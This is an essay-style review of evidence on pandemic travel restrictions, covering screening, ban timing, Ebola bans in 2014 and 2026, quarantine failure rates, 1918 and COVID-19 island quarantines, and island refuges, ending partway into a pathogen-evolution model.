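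An earlier review by Grépin and colleagues found that travel bans and border screening delayed the start of COVID-19 epidemics by one to three weeks, depending on when the measures began. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026) adds that the underlying studies varied widely in how they tested their models and allowed for other measures. By 2024, Grépin and colleagues thought the evidence had come to favour some travel measures, especially quarantine combined with testing, if countries applied them early and widely enough. This supports managing arrivals more than banning flights from selected countries, and it fits the experience of the few places that kept COVID-19 out for long periods.

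### Screening travellers

Screening is meant to detect infected passengers while letting travel continue. In one simulation that Ryu and colleagues list, detecting 37% of infected travellers at the border delayed an influenza epidemic by about four days. An analysis of the 2009 pandemic found average delays of 7 to 12 days, but the uncertainty range extended from no delay to a month.

Checking travellers for symptoms usually finds few infected people. Bates and colleagues report that a review by Mouchtouri and colleagues found extremely low detection rates. The review also identified benefits that are harder to measure, such as discouraging ill people from travelling and telling passengers what to do if they fall ill later. All eight countries that Bates and colleagues studied quickly replaced symptom checks for COVID-19 with diagnostic tests.

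Screening passengers before departure requires far fewer airports than screening arrivals worldwide. Because flights are short, few infected passengers become detectable on the way, so a second check on landing adds little. But a test at either end can miss people infected in the previous few days, as the earlier simulations of pre-departure testing showed.

Quarantine can also deal with these recent infections. In the model by Arino and colleagues, quarantine substantially reduced average infections only if it prevented more than about 80% of transmission from arrivals and began while the source had few detected cases. A high detection rate after arrival made a less strict quarantine more effective.

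Testing travellers is most useful when infection is much more common abroad than at home. Shubin and colleagues estimate that, between May and August 2020, travellers to Finland and Norway from the other Nordic countries were over a hundred times as likely to be infectious as local residents. A test at the border was therefore potentially a hundred times as likely to find a case as a test of a random resident without symptoms. In Sweden, infection was more common among residents than among Nordic visitors until mid-August, so testing residents would have found more cases.

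### When to act

Arino and colleagues also tested when a community should ban all travel. They compared a ban that starts after a set number of detected cases in the receiving community with one that starts after a set number at the source. R0 was 1.5 in both places, and without a ban an average of 49.4% of the receiving community caught the disease.

| What triggers the ban | Reduction in average infections |
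|---|---|
| The first few detected cases at the source | More than 98% |
| A reproduction number of at least 1 at the source (about day 34) | 94% |
| The first detected case at home (about day 73) | 73% |
| Eleven detected cases at home | Less than 20% |

Local detection comes late because infected people arrive before they have symptoms, and some are never tested. Even stopping travel after 60 cases had been detected at the source worked better than stopping it after the first case was detected at home. The effect depended on the day travel stopped, and it made little difference whether the trigger used total cases, recent cases or the reproduction number at the source.

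Arino and colleagues conclude that bans triggered by local cases almost always come too late. This seems too strong for a total ban at the first case, which reduced average infections from 49.4% to 13.3% of the community. At an R0 of 1.5, an epidemic that takes hold infects about 58% of people, so these averages suggest that one took hold in fewer than a quarter of the model runs with the ban, compared with about 85% without it. The conclusion is much better suited to governments that wait for a cluster of cases, because most of the benefit is gone by the eleventh case.

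Real governments have usually been slower. Canada's ban on flights from India began 47 days after the date of its first Delta sample. The model also stops all travel from its only source at once, whereas a real disease can arrive through third countries. In the runs that Arino and colleagues illustrate, each community has only 10,000 people, so the number of days would differ for a large country with busy airports.

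Acting on cases at the source requires detecting them there quickly. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, the first main Omicron lineage probably emerged around 9 October 2021, but scientists did not discover the variant until 19 November. When Canada acted a week later, the variant was already spreading in several parts of the world.

An emergency travel ban also requires the source country to report what it finds. Bates and colleagues describe the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on cross-border disease, as a bargain in which countries report outbreaks early and others limit their restrictions on travel and trade in return. A government that expects an immediate flight ban has a reason to delay reporting, and each week it waits uses up some of the time the ban was meant to gain.

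## Travel bans against Ebola in 2014 and 2026

Travel restrictions ought to work better against Ebola than against influenza or COVID-19. Ebola has killed about half of the confirmed patients in the current outbreak, but it spreads slowly, through direct contact with blood and other bodily fluids, and people aren't known to be infectious before symptoms begin. Most patients who can infect others are too ill to fly. However, infected people can still travel during the incubation period, which lasts from 2 to 21 days, and they may fall ill after landing and infect relatives or nurses.

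*Assessment of Risk to the U.S. Population from the Ebola Disease Outbreak* (Richard, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) puts the average interval between one case and the next at 10 to 16 days, compared with about three days for the influenza in the earlier examples. With the same R0 of 1.5 and an interval of 13 days, Ebola infections would double every 18 days. A 90% cut in travel would then delay the disease by 60 days under the delay formula, compared with the 13 days for influenza.

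### The flight cancellations of 2014

The largest Ebola epidemic on record began in Guinea and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone, with about 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths by 2016. In 2014 several airlines stopped flying to the three countries, and some governments barred entry to travellers from them.

Poletto and colleagues simulated the effect that year in *Assessing the impact of travel restrictions on international spread*, and found that the fall in traffic delayed the risk of spread to new countries by only a few weeks. The delay formula gives a similar result. If cases double every three weeks, halving travel delays exported cases by three weeks. A few weeks can matter more for Ebola than for influenza, because health workers can realistically end an Ebola outbreak. If they bring it under control during the delay, some cases are never exported.

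*Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions in 2014* (Otsuki and Nishiura, 2016) estimates that the same restrictions lowered a country's risk of importing a case by about 20% in relative terms, but by less than one percentage point in absolute terms because the risk was already low. Otsuki and Nishiura assumed that this risk falls as a country's effective distance from the outbreak rises, and fitted the relationship to importations between mid-July and mid-September 2014. Their method may understate the benefit, since an equal cut on every route leaves effective distances unchanged.

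Few people carried the virus far. Fanelli, Parino and colleagues note in *Risk of international importation of Bundibugyo Ebola virus disease to Europe* (2026) that most cases exported outside Africa were medical evacuations, which a travel ban wouldn't normally stop. One exception was a traveller from Liberia diagnosed in Dallas in September 2014. By then Liberia had reported almost 3,000 cases and the epidemic had reached the country's capital. American hospitals treated 11 Ebola patients during the epidemic, according to Richard and colleagues. Two health workers caught the virus in the United States, but it did not spread in the wider community.

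### The outbreak of 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a rare form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. Scientists first identified it in Uganda in 2007. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency two days later. By 2 December the DRC had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The official count listed about 2,800 of the confirmed patients as neither dead nor recovered, so the share who die may rise above the current 49.5%.

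The cumulative totals show how the pace has changed. The June figures come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), the July figures from the Federal Register's *Order Under Sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (2026), and the August and November figures from later WHO updates.

| Period | New confirmed cases in the DRC | Average per week |
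|---|---|---|
| 6 June to 12 July | 1,358 | 260 |
| 12 July to 26 August | 3,921 | 610 |
| 26 August to 17 November | 5,819 | 490 |
| 17 November to 2 December | 937 | 440 |

Confirmed cases grew quickly until some time in the summer and have since been roughly flat, perhaps falling slightly. Testing affects these figures, because a laboratory working at full capacity reports a steady number of cases even if infections are rising. In July, the American government cited assessments that the true outbreak was two to four times as large as the reported one. About 80% of new cases at the outbreak's centre had no link to a known contact of an earlier patient. Fighting in the east of the country still makes it hard to trace contacts.

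The virus has spread widely inside the DRC, reaching 69 health zones in eight provinces, but it has caused only small outbreaks in the other countries it is known to have reached:

- Uganda had confirmed 20 cases and two deaths by 12 July. Infected people crossed the border from the DRC, one of them reaching the capital, Kampala, and some passed the virus to relatives, caregivers and health workers. Ugandan officials followed 836 contacts, and the country had no new cases between 21 June and late July, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026).
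- Kenya reported its first imported case on 6 October. It went on to confirm nine cases and two deaths, with none after 19 October, according to Xinhua's *Le CDC Afrique appelle à éviter les restrictions unilatérales de voyage* (2026). Some of the nine may have caught the virus in Kenya, but the total alone doesn't show how many.
- Nigeria also had confirmed cases. By 17 November both Nigeria and Kenya had begun the 42-day countdown, twice the longest incubation period, after which a country can declare its outbreak over.

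Kenya and Nigeria don't border the DRC, so their outbreaks show that the virus can travel beyond the country's neighbours. The outbreaks also suggest that an imported case need not start an epidemic if health workers find it quickly. That is less reassuring for South Sudan, which had no confirmed cases by mid-July but has a weak health system and a long border with the affected region.

### Who banned whom

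On 18 May, three days after the outbreak became public, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred most foreign nationals who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. CDC extended the ban to permanent residents on 22 May. CDC's *Order* (2026) lists five renewals, the last on 11 October. In December the government extended until 25 May 2027 the rule that allows it to bar permanent residents, according to Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026).

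American citizens could fly home at first, but those who had been in the three countries had to land at one of four airports, where staff took their temperature and asked about symptoms. In mid-July the government said it might stop citizens leaving the DRC from boarding flights home until 21 days had passed, as Xinhua's *U.S. renews Ebola travel rules for citizens leaving DR Congo* (2026) reports.

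Since 3 November, everyone boarding a flight to the United States from any country has had to sign a statement that they have not been in the DRC in the previous 21 days. *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading to US* (James, 2026) reports that the requirement also covers citizens and people who only changed planes in the DRC, and that it is due to end on 18 December. The requirement makes it harder to avoid the ban by flying through a third country, but it relies on passengers telling the truth.

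The government gave two main reasons for restricting entry in CDC's *Amended Order Under Sections 362 & 365*. Infected people without symptoms can pass through airport screening and reach an American city within a day or two, often through a hub such as Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Dubai. Fewer arrivals would also let health workers concentrate on monitoring returning citizens. KFF's *New Ebola Quarantine Rule Bars Entry of Noncitizens, Including Green Card Holders* (2026) adds that CDC cited the difficulty of screening travellers at every port of entry.

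The argument about symptoms is weaker for Ebola than it would be for influenza. A passenger without symptoms isn't yet infectious, so health workers have time to find the case by checking on the traveller for 21 days. The argument about staff is stronger, but it depends on the number of travellers to monitor. Neither argument explains why the first order treated citizens and other travellers differently, since citizenship has no effect on the chance of infection. CDC justified the difference by pointing out that its regulations exempted citizens.

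Saudi Arabia restricted passengers from Kenya after the cases there. Qatar restricted travel from Uganda and stopped issuing some visas, but had lifted both measures by 26 November, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Welcomes Qatar's Decision to Lift Ebola-Related Travel and Visa Restrictions* (2026).

### The objections

On 17 May WHO advised all other countries against closing borders or restricting travel and trade. It said such measures usually stem from fear and "have no basis in science" (quoted by Pakenham-Walsh). dpa's *WHO* (2026) reports that WHO's emergency committee also saw no reason for travel restrictions, because the virus doesn't spread through the air or casual contact.

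Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, objected most strongly to bans on countries that had controlled their outbreaks. In July it asked the United States to remove Uganda from the list, citing the month without new cases. It proposed checks at departure and arrival, health declarations and monitoring of people with a known exposure. A week earlier, the US CDC had rejected a similar request from members of the public, saying that the outbreak crossed borders, that the situation could change quickly, and that one rule for all three countries was the most practical.

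Africa CDC made the same case for Kenya in November. Its official Wessam Mankoula said that countries that had invested in preparing for outbreaks should not be penalised, and that bans discourage open reporting. In allAfrica's *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya* (2026), the agency accepted that Saudi Arabia had a responsibility to protect its people but argued that a few imported cases did not justify the ban.

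WHO's statement is too strong if it means that bans have no effect. Keeping out infected travellers must reduce importations, and both models of the 2014 restrictions showed a small benefit. But Fanelli and colleagues warn that broad restrictions may hinder the response. For example, an American nurse who volunteers in the DRC may now have to spend three weeks in another country before going home. If that puts off enough volunteers, the outbreak could last longer and export more cases.

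The ban on Uganda looks hardest to defend on medical grounds. There had been no new cases in Uganda for a month, so a traveller who had been only there was very unlikely to be infected. CDC's argument depended on the chance that the virus would arrive again from the DRC and that Ugandan officials would miss it. That was possible, because the case count in the DRC was rising quickly in July, but Uganda had already shown it could find imported cases.

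### How likely was an imported case?

The European Union's disease control agency, ECDC, estimated the risk to Europe for 11 to 25 June in *Estimation of the importation risk of Bundibugyo virus into the EU/EEA* (2026). It simulated the two worst-affected provinces, Ituri and North Kivu, which have 13.4 million people. The simulation assumes that infected people travel as often as anyone else before they have symptoms, only 10% less with early symptoms, and 90% less with later symptoms, when they are most infectious. ECDC considers these assumptions pessimistic.

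On average, one traveller in 24,000 would bring Ebola to Europe, with a 90% uncertainty range of one in 13,000 to one in 54,000. If 100 people made the journey in those 15 days, the chance of at least one importation would be 0.45%. ECDC thinks 100 is too high. Over four months in 2018, only 66 travellers from the region flew to Belgium, the most common European destination, or about eight every 15 days.

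These figures exclude foreign health workers, who have more contact with patients, and they would need revising if the virus reached a city with a large airport. They also suggest that symptom checks at airports would be inefficient, because fever has many causes and staff would isolate and test many uninfected people for each case they found.

Fanelli and colleagues, at the EPIcx laboratory in Paris, examined what would happen if the outbreak reached better-connected places. They used passenger data for May to July 2024 to compare the number of people flying to France from the affected area under different scenarios.

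| Where the virus spreads | Importation pressure on France, relative to eastern DRC alone |
|---|---|
| Eastern DRC, western Uganda and South Sudan | About 3 times |
| The same area and Kampala | About 20 times |
| The same area and Kigali, Rwanda's capital | About 30 times |
| The same area and Kinshasa, the DRC's capital | Nearly 75 times |

These figures are relative and don't give the probability of a case in France. They are also based on passenger numbers, not on how common the infection is in each city. A few cases in Kinshasa would not make an importation 75 times as likely, because almost all the extra passengers would be uninfected. But if Kampala had an epidemic as intense as the one in the east, even a 90% cut in travel would leave France with twice its original risk. Ugandan contact tracers may therefore have protected Europe more than a European travel ban could have.

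Richard and colleagues judged infection in the general US population extremely unlikely over the three months from early June. They cite a model that put the country's relative importation risk at 1.3%. This means that about one in 77 exported cases would be expected to go to the United States, not that Ebola has a 1.3% chance of arriving there. They rated the overall risk as low instead of extremely low because even a few cases could be deadly and would take considerable resources to contain.

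### Delay when cases are flat

The delay formula gives a fixed number of days because exponential growth abroad makes up for the missing travellers. If infections are flat, nothing makes up for them. Suppose infected travellers arrive at random at an average rate of h a day. The expected wait for the first one is 1/h days. If a country cuts travel by a fraction q, it becomes

expected wait = 1/[(1 − q) × h]

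A 90% cut therefore makes the expected wait ten times as long. Halving travel doubles it.

The next table compares the wait for the first infected traveller in flat, growing and shrinking outbreaks. In each case, infected travellers initially arrive at an average rate of one every 100 days. The waits are medians, so there is an even chance that the first infected traveller arrives sooner.

| Infections abroad | Wait with normal travel | Wait with a 90% cut |
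|---|---|---|
| Double every 4 days | 15 days | 28 days |
| Double every 30 days | 41 days | 123 days |
| Stay flat | 69 days | 693 days |
| Halve every 30 days | 35% chance that one ever arrives | 4% chance that one ever arrives |

The same restriction that delays the arrival of a fast-spreading influenza by two weeks could delay the arrival of Ebola by almost two years if case numbers at the source are steady. Health workers may end the outbreak in that time, in which case a temporary ban can prevent Ebola from arriving at all, which it could hardly ever do for pandemic influenza.

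The rough plateau in the DRC since late August fits this pattern better than exponential growth does. At ECDC's rate of one importation per 24,000 travellers, with 100 travellers every 15 days, Europe would import a case about once every ten years on average. A 90% cut in travel would extend this to about a hundred years. The outbreak is unlikely to last that long, but over a single year the cut would lower the chance of an importation from about 10% to 1%.

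This is a large relative benefit but a small absolute one, and it would disappear if cases began to grow exponentially in a well-connected city. It also depends on fewer infected people travelling. A ban that mostly stops people from unaffected parts of Africa could reduce passenger numbers by 90% and barely change the risk.

Fewer importations would also mean proportionally fewer local infections where good hospitals and contact tracing keep Ebola's reproduction number below 1. The reduction matters most to countries with weak hospitals, where one missed case could start a large outbreak. These countries include the DRC's neighbours, but many people cross those borders by road or on foot, which a flight ban would not prevent.

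### What an absence of cases proves

The absence of Ebola cases after a travel ban is weak evidence that the ban worked, because importation was unlikely even without one. By ECDC's figures, even with 100 travellers every 15 days and no ban, the EU and its partner countries together would have had about a 95% chance of no importation between 15 May and 2 December. A ban that stopped 90% of infected travellers would have raised this to more than 99%.

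The calculation uses the June risk for the whole period, but the outbreak has since grown. If the risk per traveller had been five times as high throughout, the chance of no imported cases would still have been about 76% without a ban and 97% with one. An absence of cases would then be only slight evidence that the ban worked.

It also doesn't show that the ban was useless. A measure can be worthwhile even if the disaster it guards against would probably not have happened without it. A single imported case would not prove that a ban had failed either, because a ban that stops nine out of ten infected travellers still lets one in.

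Governments could provide better evidence by recording how many of the people kept out by a ban developed Ebola within 21 days. Researchers could then directly estimate how many importations the ban prevented. They could also compare countries with similar traffic from the DRC but different rules, although Ebola had reached so few countries by December that chance would probably hide any effect.

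## Complete isolation: quarantine, islands and refuges

Some places have tried to keep out every infected traveller by turning back almost everyone and quarantining the rest. If this works, they avoid an epidemic, whereas a smaller cut in travel usually only delays one.

### The arithmetic of quarantine failure

Suppose n infected travellers arrive, and quarantine fails for each of them with probability f. The chance that it never fails is

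(1 − f)ⁿ

Grout, Katar and colleagues (2021), in *Failures of quarantine systems for preventing COVID-19 outbreaks*, estimated f for Australia and New Zealand. They counted a failure whenever a border worker, a health worker or someone in the community caught the virus through the quarantine system. By mid-June 2021 there had been 32 failures among 5,206 infected travellers, so f was about 1 in 163. At that rate, the chance of no failure is 94% with ten infected arrivals, 54% with 100 and 5% with 500.

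The number of infected arrivals therefore matters as much as the quality of the quarantine. With the influenza from the earlier examples, which has an R0 of 1.5, a country that normally receives 1,000 travellers a day from places where the epidemic runs its full course would receive about 2,900 infectious travellers in total. The table is based on the same quarantine failure rate of one in 163 and a one-in-three chance that a person who carries the infection into the community starts an epidemic.

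| Travellers a day | Infected arrivals over the whole pandemic | Chance of no epidemic without quarantine | Chance of no epidemic with quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 | Practically none | 0.3% |
| 100 | 290 | Practically none | 55% |
| 10 | 29 | Less than 0.01% | 94% |
| 1 | 3 | 38% | 99% |

A 99% cut in travel by itself delays this influenza by only about 26 days. If the country also uses quarantine, it will probably escape, much like a city below the global invasion threshold, because the expected number of outbreaks falls far below one.

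The calculation assumes that the pandemic abroad ends, but COVID-19 kept circulating. Infected travellers kept arriving, and Australia and New Zealand together had a quarantine failure about once a fortnight. They stayed mostly free of the virus because many of these escapes died out on their own and officials stopped most of the others. Of the introductions identified from New Zealand's first 649 virus genomes, only 19% led to more than one further case. But Grout and colleagues also link nine lockdowns to quarantine failures, and one failure started an outbreak in the Australian state of Victoria that killed more than 800 people.

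### How long quarantine has to last

Nishiura, Wilson and Baker (2009), in *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations*, calculated the risk that an infected traveller is still infectious on release. In a slightly simplified form, their equation for a quarantine of t days is

risk = (1 − αF) × (1 − G)

Here α is the share of infected people who ever develop symptoms, about two thirds for influenza. Of the people who develop symptoms, F is the share who have done so by day t. G is the share of all onward infection that would normally have happened by then. Staff isolate anyone who falls ill, so after about a week the remaining risk comes almost entirely from people without symptoms.

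For influenza, G rises quickly. Nishiura and colleagues found that 4.7 days of quarantine would prevent the release of 95% of infectious people, and 8.6 days would prevent the release of 99%. A rapid test would shorten these periods to 2.6 and 5.7 days. In a simulation of 8,000 arrivals, 800 of them infected, about eight were still infectious after 8.7 days, but they were so near the end of their infections that they typically infected nobody.

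A disease that people could spread for months without symptoms would be much harder to keep out. G would still be close to zero after two weeks, so quarantine would release nearly every infected person who had no symptoms unless a reliable test detected them.

The right standard also depends on the country's aim. Steyn, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals*, note that catching 95% of imported cases would be a good result for a country with an ongoing epidemic, such as Britain at the time, but would let five of every 100 infected arrivals into a country without the virus. They found New Zealand's system of 14 days' quarantine and two tests highly effective, provided nobody caught the virus inside the facilities.

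Some people caught COVID-19 in quarantine facilities. *Vaccination and testing of the border workforce for COVID-19* lists 14 known border breaches in New Zealand between July 2020 and March 2021. Six began with infected quarantine workers and three with transmission between recent arrivals. The other five began with port workers, aircrew or other border staff, or had no known cause.

Grout and colleagues recommend admitting fewer people from badly affected countries and moving quarantine out of city hotels. They point to Howard Springs, a former workers' camp near Darwin that had no failures. This is weak evidence for camps, however, because the whole Northern Territory had only 153 infected travellers. At Australia's average failure rate, the territory would have had about a 45% chance of no failures.

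### Samoa and the quarantines of 1918

Most countries that quarantined ships in 1918 failed to keep influenza out, according to *Back to the Future*. Either the virus was already ashore, or infected people landed before they had symptoms. A few islands in the South Pacific did much better. McLeod, Baker and colleagues compared their border rules, arrival dates and death rates in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (2008).

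| Place | Quarantine for everyone on board | Arrival of the pandemic | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | 7 days | August 1919 | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | 7 days, imposed by Australia | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None | Autumn 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Only people with symptoms | 1918 | 52 |
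| Tahiti | Only people with symptoms | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | No strict quarantine | 1918 | 220 |

The most striking comparison is between Western Samoa and American Samoa. Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its population, the worst recorded death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic. American Samoa, with about 8,000 people, began its quarantine on 23 November 1918 and recorded no influenza deaths, even when the virus arrived in 1920. At Western Samoa's death rate, it would have lost more than 1,500 people. Food shortages and a lack of medical help also contributed to the deaths in Western Samoa, so border policy may not explain the whole difference.

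Australia had a harder task, because ships were bringing its soldiers home from Europe. *Back to the Future* dates the breach of Australia's quarantine to December 1918, slightly earlier than McLeod and colleagues do. Slow travel helped because an outbreak on board was less likely to be still going on after a long voyage, according to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*. Australian officials also took the temperature of people in quarantine at least once a day.

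The death rates in the table are less informative than the arrival dates. Among places without strict quarantine, the rates range from 7 to 220 per 1,000, so poverty, earlier immunity and medical care must have mattered a great deal. Why the disease was milder where it arrived late is also unclear. McLeod and colleagues suggest that the virus may have weakened over time but found no good data to support this. Mauritius suffered heavy losses despite a long delay, so delay is not always enough.

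### COVID-19 behind closed borders

Australia and New Zealand required 14 days in a quarantine facility from everyone they let in. Taiwan used both quarantine facilities and home quarantine, and monitored people at home electronically. It had few outbreaks and needed no lockdowns. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, group these three with China and Singapore as the places that clearly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus. Across 2020 and 2021, the five averaged 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected from past trends, while the other 188 countries and territories averaged 167 more than expected.

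Most Pacific island states closed their borders quickly. Arino and colleagues note that 11 of 25 Pacific countries and territories had reported no COVID-19 cases by mid-February 2021. Tuvalu reported its first case in May 2022, in border quarantine, after vaccinating its population.

Boyd and colleagues' figures stop at the end of 2021, when several of these places were still closed. If isolation had only postponed the deaths, they would have come after reopening. A 2025 article in Public Health Expert Briefing compares excess deaths through 2023 in six rich island countries. New Zealand had the lowest rate, at 20 per 100,000, and the United Kingdom had the highest, at 390. At the British rate, New Zealand would have lost about 18,000 more people. Most New Zealanders had caught the virus by then, but usually after vaccination.

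Western Australia reopened in a similar way. The state had kept its border closed even to other Australians. By mid-January 2022, it had officially recorded 0.3 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 25 in Victoria. The more infectious Omicron variant began to spread there shortly before the state reopened on 2 March (Baum and Adams, 2022, *Pandemic Refuges*). By then, vaccination had greatly reduced the benefit of staying closed.

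China had more trouble with Omicron. In spring 2022 Hong Kong had a large and deadly wave, and Shanghai's lockdown was strict enough to cause food shortages. Baum and Adams suggest that a place that still receives travellers may be unable to keep out a virus this infectious. Vaccines can help protect a quarantine system as well as the wider population. In simulations by Zachreson, Shearer and colleagues (*COVID-19 in low-tolerance border quarantine systems*, 2022), when R0 doubled from 3 to 6, a vaccine had to be more than 60% effective in travellers and quarantine workers to keep the risk from breaches at its old level.

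### Geography, wealth and good government

Four of the five places that pursued elimination are islands, and all five had governments able to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. They might have had fewer deaths than average under any policy. Islands as a group had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 in 2020 and 2021, compared with 194 elsewhere.

After Boyd and colleagues adjusted for national income and island status, longer periods of the tightest border restrictions were still associated with lower mortality among islands, but not elsewhere. The association weakened when they also adjusted for government corruption in the smaller group of countries with data. This suggests some of the apparent benefit of closed borders came from competent government. The comparison of strategies may also overstate the benefit of elimination, because researchers are more likely to describe a country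 as pursuing elimination if it succeeded.

*Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* gives a less favourable result. It matched island countries that closed their borders completely with similar ones that had not, and found no significant fall in the rate of new cases afterwards. But many countries closed their borders when the virus was already spreading inside them, and closures often still let citizens return. The result is good evidence that closing a border doesn't end a local epidemic, but it is little guide to the effect of closing one before the virus arrives and quarantining everyone who still enters.

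A country did not have to be an island or pursue elimination to keep mortality low. China did so even though it has the world's longest land border and the virus first spread there. Iceland did well with very extensive testing and no lockdown, though it also required quarantine from early in the pandemic. The strongest evidence for isolation is that some countries had almost no infections for many months while the virus was common nearly everywhere else. Any country with as much travel but no quarantine would have imported it repeatedly.

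### Refuges for the worst pandemics

A *refuge* is a place meant to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe so that they can rebuild. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argue in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that a successful refuge must be isolated from the catastrophe and able to supply itself. Their most demanding standard is surface independence, surviving without any contact with the Earth's surface. Underground refuges would need to get rid of waste heat. Refuges in space would be very expensive, although Baum and colleagues suggest adding them to missions that would fly anyway.

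Islands are a cheaper option, and millions of people already live on suitable ones. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, using measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest far behind. A 2021 update, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, ranked the top three in the same order.

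COVID-19 provided a partial test of islands as refuges. Baum and Adams list estimated deaths per 100,000 by January 2022 for the ten highest-rated islands in the update. New Zealand had 1.5, Australia 11 and Iceland 18. But Trinidad and Tobago, also among the ten, had 340, more than the United States, so natural advantages evidently don't protect an island if it doesn't keep the virus out.

Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, look for much smaller and more remote places. Their ideal island is thousands of kilometres from large settlements, has no airport, and can supply its own food, water and energy. It also has a harbour, high ground in case of tsunamis, and between 100 and 1,000 people, which is roughly their estimate of the smallest population that could survive long term.

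One of Turchin and Green's favourites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. It has no airport, some 3,000 sheep and a research station with about 45 people, which is fewer than their own minimum. It also has no large trees, so survivors might be unable to build ships and leave. New Zealand would be easier to reach and harder to close, but Turchin and Green think it could maintain at least mid-20th-century technology by itself.

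### Supplies, warning time and the right size of disaster

An island that shuts out people may still depend on imported fuel, medicines and machine parts. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, warn that with little or no trade, New Zealand society could break down rapidly because of problems with its energy supply and a shortage of factories for essential components. They studied a different disaster, but a pandemic that stopped factories and ports abroad could cut off the same supplies. *No Place to Hide* similarly finds that Australia would still need trade, although it appears resilient to the widest range of catastrophes.

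Baum and Adams distinguish *closed* refuges, which have no contact with the outside, from *open* ones, which allow some. Western Australia was open in this sense and kept exporting iron ore throughout the pandemic. McLeod and colleagues suggest that islands could keep trading if crews stayed on board and dock workers were under regular surveillance. This would be harder if the islands' usual trading partners had collapsed.

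A refuge must also close before the disease arrives. Under the arrival formula of Clemens and Ginn, a place with 1,000 arrivals a day would typically receive its first infected traveller about 79 days into an influenza pandemic, when about 1.4 million people abroad were infectious. That should be ample warning, but a disease that people can spread for a long time without symptoms could become just as widespread before any doctor noticed it, and the border would then close too late. In the influenza case, halving ordinary travel in advance would delay the first infected arrival by only about four days.

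In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) doubts that purpose-built refuges would often make a difference, because many catastrophes would either leave so many survivors that a refuge would add little or be so severe that the refuge would fail too. Submarine crews, existing shelters and peoples who avoid outside contact already serve as refuges to some extent. Beckstead sees more promise in the isolation and coordination that refuges might add. Isolation is better suited to pandemics than to most other disasters, because a pandemic leaves farmland and buildings intact and can't reach people who have no contact with infected people, animals or materials.

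### One country, the world and the species

Australia, New Zealand and Iceland have about 31 million people between them, or 0.4% of humanity. If all three escaped a pandemic completely, the world's death toll would fall by well under 1% unless they also helped others, which they could do by exporting food or making vaccines. China, with about 18% of humanity, could protect many more people directly, and Baum and Adams think that a catastrophe that left China largely unharmed would almost certainly not end civilisation.

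Preventing extinction takes far fewer survivors than substantially reducing the death toll. Saving a few thousand people on an island would barely change the death toll but could, on Parfit's view, matter more than all the other lives a policy saved. Without exposure to the disease, the islanders would have no immunity, so they would have to stay isolated until it had died out elsewhere or they had a vaccine. If it persisted in wild animals, they might have to wait indefinitely. Turchin and Green point out that migrating birds could carry influenza to an otherwise isolated island.

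Having several refuges helps most if they would fail for different reasons. If three islands each had an independent 50% chance of keeping a disease out, the chance that at least one escaped would be 87.5%. But if all three relied on the same warning and it came late, they could all be infected before any closed its border, so the chance that at least one escaped might be little better than 50%. A remote community that rarely receives visitors doesn't depend on that warning, so it could add more protection against extinction than another rich country with a good quarantine plan.

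## Whether long-distance mixing breeds deadlier pathogens or wider immunity

Most of the calculations so far assume that a pathogen stays the same while it spreads and that nobody is immune at the start. Over years or decades, travel could change both the pathogen and people's immunity. Some researchers fear that a well-connected world lets more aggressive strains survive. Others think that travel spreads mild infections, which leave people partly immune to worse ones. The first effect would be a reason to reduce travel permanently, and the second would be a reason not to.

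### A model in which mixing ends in collapse

A strain that spreads too aggressively can destroy itself. If it kills every host within reach, it dies out, and gentler strains elsewhere outlive it. Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, studied how much long-distance mixing it takes to remove this check. Their model is a square grid, 250 squares wide in the main tests. Each square is empty, holds healthy hosts or holds infected hosts. At every time step:

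- Healthy hosts spread into each neighbouring empty square with probability g.
- The pathogen spreads from an infected square to each neighbouring square of healthy hosts with probability τ, its transmissibility.
- Infected hosts do not reproduce. They die with probability v and leave the square empty.
- When the pathogen spreads, its transmissibility sometimes mutates to a slightly higher or lower value.

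If every square is linked only to its four nearest neighbours, a mutant with a high τ outcompetes other strains at first because it reaches healthy hosts sooner. It then empties its patch of the grid and dies out there, and healthy hosts move back in. The average τ settles at a level the hosts can sustain.

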